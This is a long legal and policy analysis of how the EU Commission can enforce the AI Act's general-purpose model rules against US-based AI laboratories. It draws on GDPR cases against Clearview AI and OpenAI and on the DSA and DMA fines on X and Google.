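# Enforcing EU AI rules on frontier laboratories based in the United States

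## How the AI Act reaches a company based in the United States

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. GPT, Claude and Gemini are GPAI models. The ChatGPT app is an AI system built on a GPT model.

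Most of the companies that train the most capable models are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters and most of their staff, records and assets in the United States. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them through its AI Office. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that national authorities police most AI systems, but the Commission alone enforces the rules on GPAI models.

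### Who is bound, and since when

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a GPAI model on the EU market. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. It places the model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of business, whether free or paid. A Californian laboratory that lets customers in Lyon use its model through an online interface has therefore placed it on the EU market, even if the laboratory has no office in Europe. The European Commission confirms in its published answers on GPAI models that the Act applies wherever the provider is established.

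The AI Act binds a foreign provider of a model only if the model is offered on the EU market. For AI systems, it also binds a foreign provider when someone uses the system's output in the EU. *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which shows both the old and the amended wording, has no such output rule for models. A laboratory therefore has no obligations under Chapter V for a model that it keeps away from European customers. However, under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a developer whose model reaches the EU inside another firm's product counts as the model's provider there, unless the developer clearly excluded the EU from distribution. The Act also exempts research and development before release.

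According to the European Commission, the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before that day into compliance. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* gives for requests for information. In the year between, the AI Office could talk to providers but could not compel them (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

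The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act a week before the powers began. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for GPAI models. It also seems to have left the core powers over models unchanged. The Commission's help site prints the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 and flags amended passages, and its pages for *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* show no such flags.

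### What a provider owes

Article 53 applies to every GPAI provider. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must give this technical documentation to the AI Office on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information about its capabilities and limits to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that releases its model openly, including the weights, does not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other firms unless the model carries systemic risk.

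Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable GPAI models could cause. The law presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

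Article 55 adds heavier duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The security duty applies even if the servers are in Texas, in a building that EU officials have no right to enter.

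### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the EU before it markets a GPAI model there. This gives the regulator a point of contact within the EU. Friedl (2025) points out that EU lawmakers have used the same mechanism in data protection, platform regulation, cybersecurity and medical devices.

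The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and that the provider has met its duties. It keeps a copy of that documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model's launch. On a reasoned request, it must give the AI Office whatever is necessary to demonstrate compliance, and it must cooperate in any action the AI Office takes concerning the model. The AI Office may write to the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. A representative with reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why, which would presumably give the AI Office cause to investigate.

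The representative apparently cannot be fined. Article 101 allows fines only on providers of GPAI models. Article 99, the general article on penalties, does list authorised representatives, but only those appointed under Article 22, for high-risk AI systems. The Omnibus appears to have left this unchanged, judging from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new wording. It could be argued that member states can penalise the representative, because Article 99 also requires them to lay down penalties for infringements by "operators", which the Act defines to include authorised representatives. But Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which contains Article 54, so it is hard to see which national authority would impose such a penalty. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the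 EU's law on online platforms, explicitly lets authorities hold a foreign company's legal representative liable for non-compliance.

The representative also cannot hand over information it does not have. The provider must enable it to carry out its tasks, but internal messages, incident logs and unreleased test results stay wherever the provider keeps them. If the representative's answer is incomplete, the provider risks the fine.

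No other European business is answerable for the model either. The Act puts duties on importers and distributors of AI systems, whom national authorities can often reach easily, but Freshfields, a law firm, notes that neither role exists for GPAI models.

### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and do not specify what "state of the art" testing involves. The GPAI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

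Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. In July 2025, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act requires.

Refusing to sign the Code has modest legal consequences. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Code is still not binding, and the Commission could not fine Meta for declining to sign.

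### The Commission's powers over a model

The AI Office can open a case based on its own monitoring or a warning from others. Firms that build on a model may complain about its provider through the route described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A scientific panel of independent experts can send a formal alert about a risk, and laboratory employees can use a whistleblower tool.

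The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and specify the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request. A company can be fined just for ignoring a request, which is why an analysis on Mondaq treats these requests as legally binding.

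Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. It may then run an evaluation if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and can request access through an API (the interface through which other software queries a model) or other technical means, including access to source code. Article 92 does not make a launch in the EU wait for the AI Office's approval. It also contains no rule that lets the Commission demand an evaluation before release, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission may do so.

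If the Commission finds a problem, it can request under Article 93 that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also accept a provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and close the matter. A request to mitigate a systemic risk must rest on an Article 92 evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern, so a provider can block such a request by refusing access. The Commission could still fine the provider for the refusal, or go straight to restriction or withdrawal, for which Article 93 sets no such precondition. But withdrawal would be a drastic step against a model the AI Office had not examined, and the provider would argue this in court.

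Article 101 caps fines for GPAI providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million; for Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower cap, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or deny access, but the European Commission's text of Article 101 has one cap for every kind of breach. He seems to have mixed up Article 101 with Article 99, where the lower cap applies to misleading answers about AI systems.

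The difference between models and systems has mattered more since the Omnibus, because the AI Office now also supervises most AI systems built on the provider's own model, very likely including ChatGPT and the Claude app. Its new powers over these systems include on-site inspections and penalties that accrue daily, neither of which it can use for the models inside them.

| Breach | Ceiling for a GPAI model | Ceiling for an AI system under the AI Office |
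|---|---|---|
| Breaking a duty | 3% or €15m | 3% or €15m; 7% or €35m for a prohibited practice |
| False or incomplete answer | 3% or €15m | 1% or €7.5m |
| Refusing access | 3% or €15m | 3% or €15m |
| Ignoring a corrective measure | 3% or €15m | 3% or €15m |
| Continued defiance, per day | No power | 5% of average daily income or turnover |

*The higher of the two figures applies, except to smaller companies in the case of AI systems.*

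Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but no provision allows the Commission to impose one on a GPAI provider. In the text that Osborne Clarke compiled, the daily penalties and the inspections appear only in Articles 75a to 75c, which concern AI systems. The AI Office may use these powers only to enforce the duties attached to systems, so it cannot use them for a question about a model's systemic risk.

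Before fining a GPAI provider, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings, hear its reply and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The company can then challenge the decision before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so they may cancel, reduce or increase it. Bringing a case does not automatically suspend the decision; the company has to request a suspension.

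### Making rules for a foreign company, and enforcing them

Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," which is right about the rules but only partly right about the means of enforcing them. International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, a state's power to make rules for conduct or persons abroad, from jurisdiction to enforce, its power to carry out those rules by searching premises, seizing property or collecting money. Jurisdiction to enforce normally ends at the border. In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the classic authority, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule permitting it.

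On the power to prescribe, EU law is generous. The leading modern case is *Intel v Commission*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2017. In 2009 the Commission had fined Intel, the American chip maker, €1.06 billion for rebates and payments that rewarded computer makers for avoiding its rival AMD. Some of the arrangements were with Lenovo, a Chinese company, and concerned chips for delivery in China. Intel argued that these were none of the EU's business. The Court disagreed and accepted what lawyers call the qualified effects test: the EU may apply its competition law to conduct abroad if it is foreseeable that the conduct will have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Probable effects are enough. The Court also looked at Intel's strategy as a whole, so Intel could not escape by splitting it into agreements that each looked too small or too distant to matter. (Intel won on other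 grounds. The Court sent the case back over the Commission's treatment of the rebates, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022.)

The EU hardly needs the effects test to justify applying the AI Act to a company that sells a model in the EU, because the company is doing business there and few states would dispute the EU's right to attach conditions. The test becomes useful where Article 55 governs what a laboratory does in the United States, such as how it secures its servers or which risks it looks for during development. A provider might object that these are American activities under American law. The Commission could answer that a stolen or dangerous model would have foreseeable and substantial effects in Europe. I expect the Court of Justice would find that answer persuasive, but it developed the test for competition law and has not yet ruled on the AI Act. American courts have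 applied their own effects test in antitrust cases since 1945, which makes it harder for US companies to call the idea illegitimate in principle.

### What the Commission can do from Brussels

The Commission can request information without anyone's permission. It can address the request to the company's representative in the EU, which avoids any dispute about serving official documents in the United States, and the representative should already hold the technical documentation. For everything else, the Commission needs the company's cooperation. EU officials cannot search an office in San Francisco, and even the new inspection powers over AI systems would apply only to premises inside the EU.

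A US court could help in theory. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets federal district courts order people to produce evidence for foreign proceedings. In 2004, at an earlier stage of the dispute between Intel and AMD, the US Supreme Court held that the statute could cover a Commission competition investigation. AMD had requested the documents, and the Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want the help. The district court eventually denied AMD's request. A judge may therefore refuse to order evidence even when the statute allows it, and whether the statute would extend to an AI Act inquiry is an open question.

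Evaluation depends much more on the company's cooperation. The AI Office can buy access to a public model like any other customer and test it, but that version has the provider's safeguards switched on, so the tests reveal little about the underlying model. The Office needs the provider to grant access to source code, internal tools and versions without safeguards. A US authority may also have to agree if export controls cover the model.

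Geography helps the Commission somewhat with corrective measures, because the activity it wants stopped is happening in Europe. A provider can withdraw a model from the EU by closing European accounts, without changing its business at home. But the provider has to do this itself, because Article 93 addresses only providers and gives the Commission no way to order a cloud company or an internet provider to cut the model off. If the model provider refuses, the Commission can only fine it again. For AI systems, EU product-safety law allows authorities to have access to an online interface restricted when there is no other effective way to address a serious risk, and the Omnibus extended those powers to the AI Office for the systems it supervises.

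The Commission can impose that fine alone, and the EU courts can uphold it without American involvement. Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union then makes the decision enforceable in every member state through the national courts and bailiffs. They can seize what the provider itself owns there, such as a bank account or money owed by European customers. It is less certain that they can seize a European subsidiary's property, because Article 101 of the AI Act imposes the fine on the provider, which may be the American parent. To reach assets in the United States, the Commission would need a US court to enforce the fine. European authorities have struggled to collect even much smaller fines from Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with little to seize in Europe.

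## Clearview AI and OpenAI in Italy: collecting a fine from a US company

The Commission has had the power to fine model providers only since August 2026, so the evidence on collecting such fines comes from the EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). National data protection authorities have enforced it since 2018. It applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Several authorities relied on the monitoring rule to fine Clearview AI, which says it has no customers in the EU. OpenAI had users across Europe when the Italian authority acted against it, and its case went very differently.

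### Clearview AI

Clearview, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and turns each into a biometric code. Police forces, mostly American, upload a picture of an unknown person and search for matches. The database held more than 30 billion photos when the Dutch authority examined it, according to Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros*. It includes photos of Europeans whether or not anyone in Europe buys the service.

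Four EU countries have fined the company a total of €95.7 million:

| Country | Date | Amount | Clearview's objection | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20m | No premises or customers in Italy or the EU, so the GDPR does not apply | None reported |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m | The same | None reported |
| France | October 2022 and May 2023 | €20m, then €5.2m for ignoring the order to stop | The same; also that it cannot tell which faces belong to French residents | None reported |
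| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5m, and up to €5.1m more if it carries on | The same; also that the decision is "unenforceable" | None reported |

In a reply printed by Tech Monitor, Clearview called the Dutch decision to fine it "unlawful, devoid of due process" and unenforceable. It filed no objection in the Netherlands and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. A company with a Dutch bank account would probably have contested a fine that large.

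Clearview is also an extreme case because it had little cash. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of American privacy claims that gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million, instead of money. At that valuation, the European fines came to nearly half of the company's value, so some of them might have gone unpaid even if Clearview had been based in the EU.

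Clearview has argued its case at length only in Britain. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 under the GDPR and the nearly identical British version of it. Clearview appealed. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal accepted that the law's territorial reach extended to Clearview's activities but ruled that their subject matter fell outside the law (11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*), because Clearview served foreign police and security agencies, whose work the GDPR does not regulate.

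In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling and held that the regulator did have jurisdiction. Selling to governments does not exempt a private company from it. The lower tribunal must now hear Clearview's other objections to the fine, according to A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*. That hearing may be delayed, because the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission in December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). British law bars the regulator from collecting the penalty until the appeals end. If the regulator wins them all, it will hold a valid fine against a company with nothing to seize in Britain. The Dutch authority has been in the same position since 2024.

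### Going after customers and directors

The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview and warned Dutch organisations that they would face penalties for using it. Penalising users can work, since a Dutch police force cannot ignore a Dutch regulator. Sweden's authority had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service. But this approach only keeps Clearview out of a market where the company says it does not operate, and the photos stay in its database. Chapter V of the AI Act gives the Commission no similar option, because it places no duty on a model provider's customers.

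Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Dutch authority, also announced an investigation into whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. According to NL Times, he argued that directors are liable if they know of a violation and have the authority to stop it but don't. The authority does not appear to have fined any of them since. A Dutch fine on a director who lives in New York would be about as hard to collect as one on the company.

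Criminal law puts more pressure on individuals. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint with prosecutors against Clearview and its executives. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so in Section 63 of its Data Protection Act. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) says the executives could face jail. PPC Land's headline, *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, is overstated, since a complaint is only a request for prosecutors to investigate.

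A conviction would mainly restrict where the executives could travel. Section 63 carries a maximum of one year in prison, and the Austria-US extradition treaty covers only offences punishable by more than one year, so the United States would apparently have no duty to extradite them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine only the provider and cannot pursue a laboratory's managers.

### ChatGPT goes offline in Italy

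On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice. OpenAI itself took ChatGPT offline for Italian users, as Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reported; the Garante had not blocked the website.

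The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and set conditions, most due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it used their data, give them a way to object to training on it, let people correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

ChatGPT became available again in Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and linked it from the sign-up page, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It had also added a form that let users across Europe, not just in Italy, keep their chats out of the training data.

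When the Garante issued its order, OpenAI had almost nothing in Europe to seize, and its Irish subsidiary was six days old. It was about as hard to collect from as Clearview, but it still met most of the order's conditions within a month. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, and probably also wanted to stop other countries from copying the ban. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes only because a regulator forced it to. It adds two later examples from Ireland, neither of which involved a fine. In 2024 Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after talks with the Irish Data Protection Commission, and X gave up training its Grok chatbot on such posts after the same regulator took it to court.

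### The €15 million fine

The Garante kept investigating and formally charged OpenAI in January 2024. It adopted its decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had told people too little about this. It also found that OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages, had not notified the authority of the March 2023 data breach, and had never run the media campaign. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

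OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. One of its arguments was that the fine far exceeded its revenue in Italy at the time (Punto Informatico, *OpenAI*, 2026).

In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million from a major bank or insurer, payable on first demand. OpenAI provided one in May. If OpenAI had then lost the case, the Garante could have collected the money from the guarantor without going to an American court.

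On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI in full and released the guarantee. It held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, because OpenAI had acquired a recognised European establishment in Dublin. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante could still appeal when the ruling came out, but no appeal seems to have become public since.

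### How an office in Dublin moved the case

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles personal data across several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. If a company has no establishment in the EU, every national authority can act against it. In July 2026, for example, the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000. The company's failings included naming an EU representative late, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (2026) reported.

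OpenAI was in that exposed position when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It incorporated OpenAI Ireland in March 2023, but the Irish authority did not formally recognise the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment until 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante brought its charges.

The Garante tried to divide the case. It kept the breaches it considered finished before February 2024 and, as its *ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation* (2024) explains, sent Ireland the file on possible breaches that were still continuing. The court rejected this division. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate, said that pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company sets up in the EU. The Board wrote that the problem arose "mainly" with continuing breaches, and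 the court took that word to mean that finished breaches could move too. Only a final decision settles which authority is competent, and the Garante made its decision nine months too late. The court also noted that other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the alleged breaches now. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that Ireland will take them up and says that the file "merely changes hands." *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, questions whether Ireland can. It argues that the Irish authority's competence comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which had no legal recognition until after the company's conduct around the launch was over. On that view, the ruling removed Italy's power without giving it to any other authority.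 DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could similarly wipe out every pending case against it by opening an office in the EU just before the first fine.

The court plainly assumed that Ireland could take over, as did the Board in its opinion. But neither explained what would give Ireland power over earlier conduct, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU. In the meantime, the ruling gives any American company under investigation by several national authorities a good reason to complete the paperwork for an Irish establishment quickly.

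When a case reaches Ireland, collecting the fine can take years. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) repeats noyb's claim that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on large technology companies. Billions of euros of those fines were under appeal, and the companies have large offices in Dublin, so the low figure reflects slow courts more than money that Ireland cannot reach. noyb, which campaigns against the Irish authority, presents the figure as proof that the authority does not enforce the law.

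Opening a subsidiary in Dublin halfway through an investigation would not help a laboratory avoid a fine under Chapter V of the AI Act, because only the Commission can impose one and its AI Office would still handle the case. The GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act, however, so a complaint about personal data in a training set would still go to the Irish regulator.

Even with central enforcement, the Commission could lose in court on other grounds. Shortly before the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The Commission must also prove fault, so a fine on a model provider could fail in the same way.

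### Why an American court would not collect the fine

Inside the EU, a Commission fine is unusually easy to enforce. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an authority in the member state concerned attaches an order for enforcement and may check only that the decision is authentic. The Commission can then have bailiffs collect the fine under that country's ordinary debt-collection rules. A national court can hear a complaint that the bailiffs have behaved improperly, but only the EU courts can suspend enforcement.

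Forced collection is rarely necessary. A company that appeals against a Commission fine normally either pays provisionally or provides a bank guarantee, much as OpenAI did in Rome. Intel paid its competition fine up front, and the Commission returned the money after Intel won in court.

Article 299 has no effect in California. American courts often enforce foreign judgments, including European ones, when a private party has won damages or a contract claim, but they do not enforce foreign penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

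The Supreme Court decided what counts as a penalty in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). Collis Huntington had lent money to a New York company. One of its directors, Henry Attrill, had signed a certificate falsely stating that investors had paid for all the company's shares. A New York statute made directors who did this personally liable for the company's debts, and Huntington won a judgment against Attrill for the amount he was owed. When he tried to enforce it in Maryland, the courts there refused because they considered the statute penal.

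The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the law was meant to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to a private person harmed by the wrongdoing. Huntington was a creditor recovering his own money, so Maryland could not refuse his claim. Under this test, an AI Act fine is a punishment, because a public authority imposes it for breach of a public duty, sets the amount partly by the gravity of the offence, and pays the money into the EU budget.

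Many states have since put the rule into legislation. The Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, a 2005 model law that California and Delaware have adopted, governs when courts recognise foreign money judgments. It expressly excludes judgments for taxes and any "fine or other penalty." A judge could in theory still enforce a foreign fine out of courtesy to the other country, since the exclusion does not forbid recognition, but the older case law is firmly against doing so.

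Having the General Court uphold the fine first would not get the Commission round the American rule against enforcing foreign penalties, because the judgment would still be for a fine. Suing in the United States as an ordinary creditor looks no more promising. American courts apply a similar rule to foreign taxes. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, sued American cigarette makers in New York over smuggling, and in 2004 a federal appeals court refused to let it recover lost customs duties and taxes there.

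Courts in other countries, including England, also refuse to collect foreign fines and taxes. If European governments wanted to change this rule by treaty, they would have to accept American regulators collecting penalties in Europe.

US courts can treat private awards differently from fines. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court in California considered a French award of about €2 million against an American art editor who had reproduced photographs of Picasso's works after a French court forbade it. The award was an *astreinte*, a sum that builds up when someone defies a court order. The appeals court held that it was not a penalty under the uniform act because the money went to the copyright holder. A European who won damages from a laboratory might therefore be able to collect them in California even if the Commission could not collect a fine there, although the AI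 Act itself creates no right to damages.

### What the Commission could seize in Europe

The American rule matters much less for a laboratory that sells in Europe than it did for Clearview. The GDPR could bind Clearview even if it sold nothing in the EU, but Chapter V of the AI Act applies to a model provider only if its model is on the EU market. In most cases, European customers are therefore paying someone for the model.

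Bailiffs can freeze the provider's bank accounts. They can also attach debts, which means ordering someone who owes the provider money to pay the creditor instead. If a German manufacturer owes an American laboratory €2 million for access to its model, a German court can direct that payment to the Commission. The manufacturer has no reason to resist, since it owes the same amount either way.

European customers often have no contract with the American parent, which complicates collection. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell in Europe through Irish subsidiaries, which are separate legal persons. If the Commission fines only the parent, the subsidiary can argue that the fine does not apply to its accounts or its customers' payments.

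The Commission could respond by addressing the decision to both companies, if it can show that both act as the provider of the model. It could also argue by analogy with competition law, which treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking. In *Sumal* (2021) the Court of Justice held that the victim of a cartel may claim damages from a subsidiary for its parent's conduct if the two form one economic unit and the subsidiary's business is linked to the infringement. But Article 101 of the AI Act refers to providers rather than undertakings, and it is not known whether the Court would apply the same approach.

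Even if the Irish subsidiary owes nothing, the parent's shares in it are property in Ireland, and a creditor can ask the Irish courts for a charge over them. The subsidiary also has to pay its parent for the models it sells, whether through licence fees, service charges or dividends. Each of those payments is a debt that a company within reach of the Irish courts owes to the company the Commission has fined. A laboratory could rearrange its contracts to make collection harder, but it would struggle to move European revenue to the United States without someone in Europe owing it money at some point.

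Paying the fine is also cheaper than leaving the EU market. For a laboratory that earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, the largest possible fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, equals about eight weeks of EU sales. A laboratory that left would lose more than that within two months, and the losses would continue for as long as it stayed away. Political retaliation from Washington could change the Commission's willingness to impose a fine, but it would have little effect on whether paying is cheaper once the fine exists.

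Google and Meta would find it even harder to refuse to pay a fine, since they own data centres in Europe and earn billions from advertising there. Refusing would be easier for a young laboratory that rents its computers and sells through an American cloud company. Its European customers may owe money only to the cloud company, which may pay the laboratory within the United States. The Commission would then find little to seize in Europe, although the laboratory would still want to keep selling there.

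The laboratories most likely to become another Clearview are those with little to lose in Europe. One would be a laboratory that breaks the rules, then leaves the EU and moves its money out before regulators decide the case. Another would be a company that releases a powerful model's weights for free. The AI Act still applies to it, but Europeans can use the model without paying the company. If it ignores the fine and closes the download page, the copies Europeans have already downloaded will keep working.

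## The fines on X and Google: how Washington responds to EU penalties

A laboratory with European revenue has good reason to pay an AI Act fine, so enforcement depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to impose one. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act, but it has enforced two other digital laws against American companies while the US government was threatening to retaliate. The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows it to fine online platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers, and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offenders.

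### X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million. Chan reported for the Associated Press that this was the first time the EU had found a company in breach of the DSA, after a two-year investigation. One ground was the blue checkmark, which used to show that the company had verified an account but which X now sold to anyone. The Commission found the mark misleading (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*) and thought it exposed users to scams and impersonation (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). It also found that X's public ad archive was unreliable and that X had kept researchers from its public data.

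The day before the EU fined X, Vice President JD Vance complained that it was about to punish the company for refusing to censor its users. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused Europe of targeting American companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital policy commissioner, denied that the fine was censorship, Tech Digest reported.

X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, alleging a superficial investigation and breaches of its right to defend itself. It is unclear whether X has paid the fine, provided a bank guarantee or won a suspension.

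On 23 December 2025, less than three weeks after the fine, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a French former EU commissioner who had overseen the DSA and much of the work on the AI Act. The other four were campaigners: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Rubio accused them of pushing American platforms to suppress American opinions.

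He had announced the underlying policy in May 2025. It relies on an immigration provision that lets the Secretary of State exclude foreigners whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. The government does not have to show that they broke any law.

Serving officials can see from the bans what might happen to them after they leave office. The bans could not affect the X decision itself, because Breton had left the Commission more than a year before it and the campaigners had no vote on it. They are hardest on people with ties to the United States. Ahmed, a US permanent resident, faced deportation until a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. An AI researcher who advises the AI Office and regularly works with American colleagues would have more to lose from a ban than most Commission officials.

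### Google

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission imposed two fines on Google under the DMA, totalling €890 million. One, of €460 million, was for placing Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results above those of rivals. The other, of €430 million, was for restricting how app developers could direct Play store users to cheaper offers elsewhere (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). PPC Land reports that the search decision is 153 pages long and covers nine Google services, including a solitaire game.

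Google had until 21 September to comply or risk daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Commission cannot impose daily penalties on providers of GPAI models.

The next day, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced a trade investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He also said that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff (Mason, *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*). Only the Commission or the EU courts can reverse an EU fine, so the most Trump can do is make the fine so expensive for Europe that the Commission withdraws it.

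Google thanked the administration for its engagement but did not wait for the fine to be dropped. On 8 September, about two weeks before the deadline, it introduced a new layout for search results in Europe. According to exchange4media's *Google revamps Search in Europe, warns of lower quality* (2026), one specialised search service now appears prominently at the top, with two others below it in less detail. Google had already changed its terms for app developers.

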